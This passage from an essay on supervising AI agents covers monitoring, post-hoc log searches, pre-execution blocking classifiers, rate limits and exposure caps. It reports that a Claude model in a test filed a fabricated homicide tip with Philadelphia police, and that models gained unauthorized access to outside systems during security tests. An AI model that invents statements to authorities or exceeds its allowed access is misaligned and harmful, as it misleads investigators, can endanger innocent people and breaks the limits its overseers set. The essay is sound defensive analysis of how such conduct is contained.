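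The table combines all three kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from protecting the fuel budget. The predictive supervisor still failed in about a quarter of the runs. It looks ahead only a fixed number of steps, so it can miss a loss that becomes critical later than that. For fuel, tracking the amount left minus the amount needed for the rest of the route would reveal the loss however far ahead it becomes critical.

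### The false police tip

All these methods assume that a supervisor could recognize the harm if it looked far enough ahead. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models did something that nobody recognized as harmful until more than two months later.

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was in an automated test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that its task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On July 18 it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases, and filled in the tip form for a real killing. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of a suspect.

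Anthropic had forbidden its Claude model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A supervisor that enforced these instructions literally could have allowed the tip, unless it classified a false statement to the police as destructive.

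The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". The impact was small largely by luck. If a detective had read the tip in July, the police might have spent weeks looking for a person who didn't exist, or questioned a real person.

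Police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report a fake murder tip sent by its AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on October 7. Faster detection could therefore have saved more than two months, and faster reporting after that about a week.

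Whether this delay is acceptable depends on how quickly other people act. A retraction makes up for a false tip only if it arrives before anyone relies on the tip. Even a one-day delay might be too long for a tip line that people read every morning, while a paper form that sits in a tray for three months would leave plenty of time for a retraction.

Finding an incident by searching logs afterward can take even longer if the search misses something. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan had left out a set of transcripts, discovered in August, that contained a fourth incident. That incident had happened in January, so it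 had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious.

Checking an action before it runs avoids this delay. Anthropic has since deployed a classifier that can block a tool call before it runs, end the task and alert a person. It is designed to detect models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. Haiku was supposed to have web access, so this classifier might not have stopped the false tip. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behavior. That is a sound fallback for a test, but a company whose agent handles customers' paperwork can't keep the agent offline for long.

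### Limiting harm when the delay is unknown

Suppose an agent files forms with outside organizations, and a fault makes every form subtly wrong. Someone notices after 72 days and stops the agent. The supervisor can't recognize the fault, but it can limit how many forms the agent files before a person notices it.

A rate limit is the simplest way to limit the damage an agent does before its errors are discovered. If the agent can file r forms a day and errors take D days to discover, it files at most r × D bad forms in that time. Over 72 days, a limit of ten a day allows 720 bad forms, and a limit of 20 an hour allows 34,560. The rate limit slows the damage and gives people more time to notice it, but if D has no known upper limit, the total number of bad forms has none either.

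A waiting period can come before or after an action takes effect. If the supervisor stages every form for two days before sending it, a person has that time to find mistakes visible in the form itself. The wait won't reveal mistakes that only the recipient's response would show, because the recipient hasn't received the form yet.

For those mistakes, the supervisor can let the agent file one form, then wait to see what happens before allowing more. A week's wait catches only problems that show up within a week. In the example, no problem would show up in that time, and the agent would then file bad forms for another 65 days. Waiting can also do harm if a form has a deadline.

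A cap on exposure limits the number of actions whose outcome is still unknown. With a cap of 50, the agent can file 50 forms, then one more each time someone confirms that an earlier form was in order. If the confirmations are accurate, the agent can't have more than 50 bad forms outstanding, whether the fault takes 72 days or ten years to appear. The account with pending payments used the same idea, with a cap of $800.

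The cap limits harm by limiting how much work the agent can do. If each confirmation takes 72 days, 50 places allow only about 250 forms a year. If the confirmations never come, the agent stops for good. Operators will be tempted to free a place automatically after, for example, 30 days without a complaint. The agent could then file 50 forms at the start, 50 on day 30 and 50 on day 60, a total of 150 before anyone notices the fault. The automatic rule turns the cap back into a rate limit, so the total again depends on the delay.

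| Limit | Bad forms filed by day 72 | Limit on the total if the delay is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ten forms a day | 720 | none |
| One form, then a week's wait, then ten a day | 651 | none |
| 50 forms without confirmation | 50 | 50 |
| 50 forms, with places freed after 30 quiet days | 150 | none |

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that an action was harmless. The Philadelphia police didn't complain about the false tip for 81 days because they didn't know it existed. An exposure cap therefore needs confirmation from someone who has checked the result, such as a clerk who has compared the form with the original documents. These checks take time and money, so operators may have to check only a sample. The cap then gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on how likely the sample is to include a bad form.

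The cap also has to apply to the combined total for all the agents that share a fault. If a company runs 1,000 copies of the agent and gives each its own cap of 50, together they can file 50,000 bad forms. Copies of one model working from the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Even a shared cap limits the total harm only if the harm from each action is limited. A $300 payment meets that condition, but a message disclosing a customer's medical history doesn't, because its recipients can keep copying it, and neither does a tip that could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. The agent shouldn't take any actions of this kind until someone has checked the particular case. Such a rule should have covered Philadelphia's tip form, but to write it, someone would have had to foresee that a model choosing its own tasks on random web pages might offer evidence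 in a murder case.
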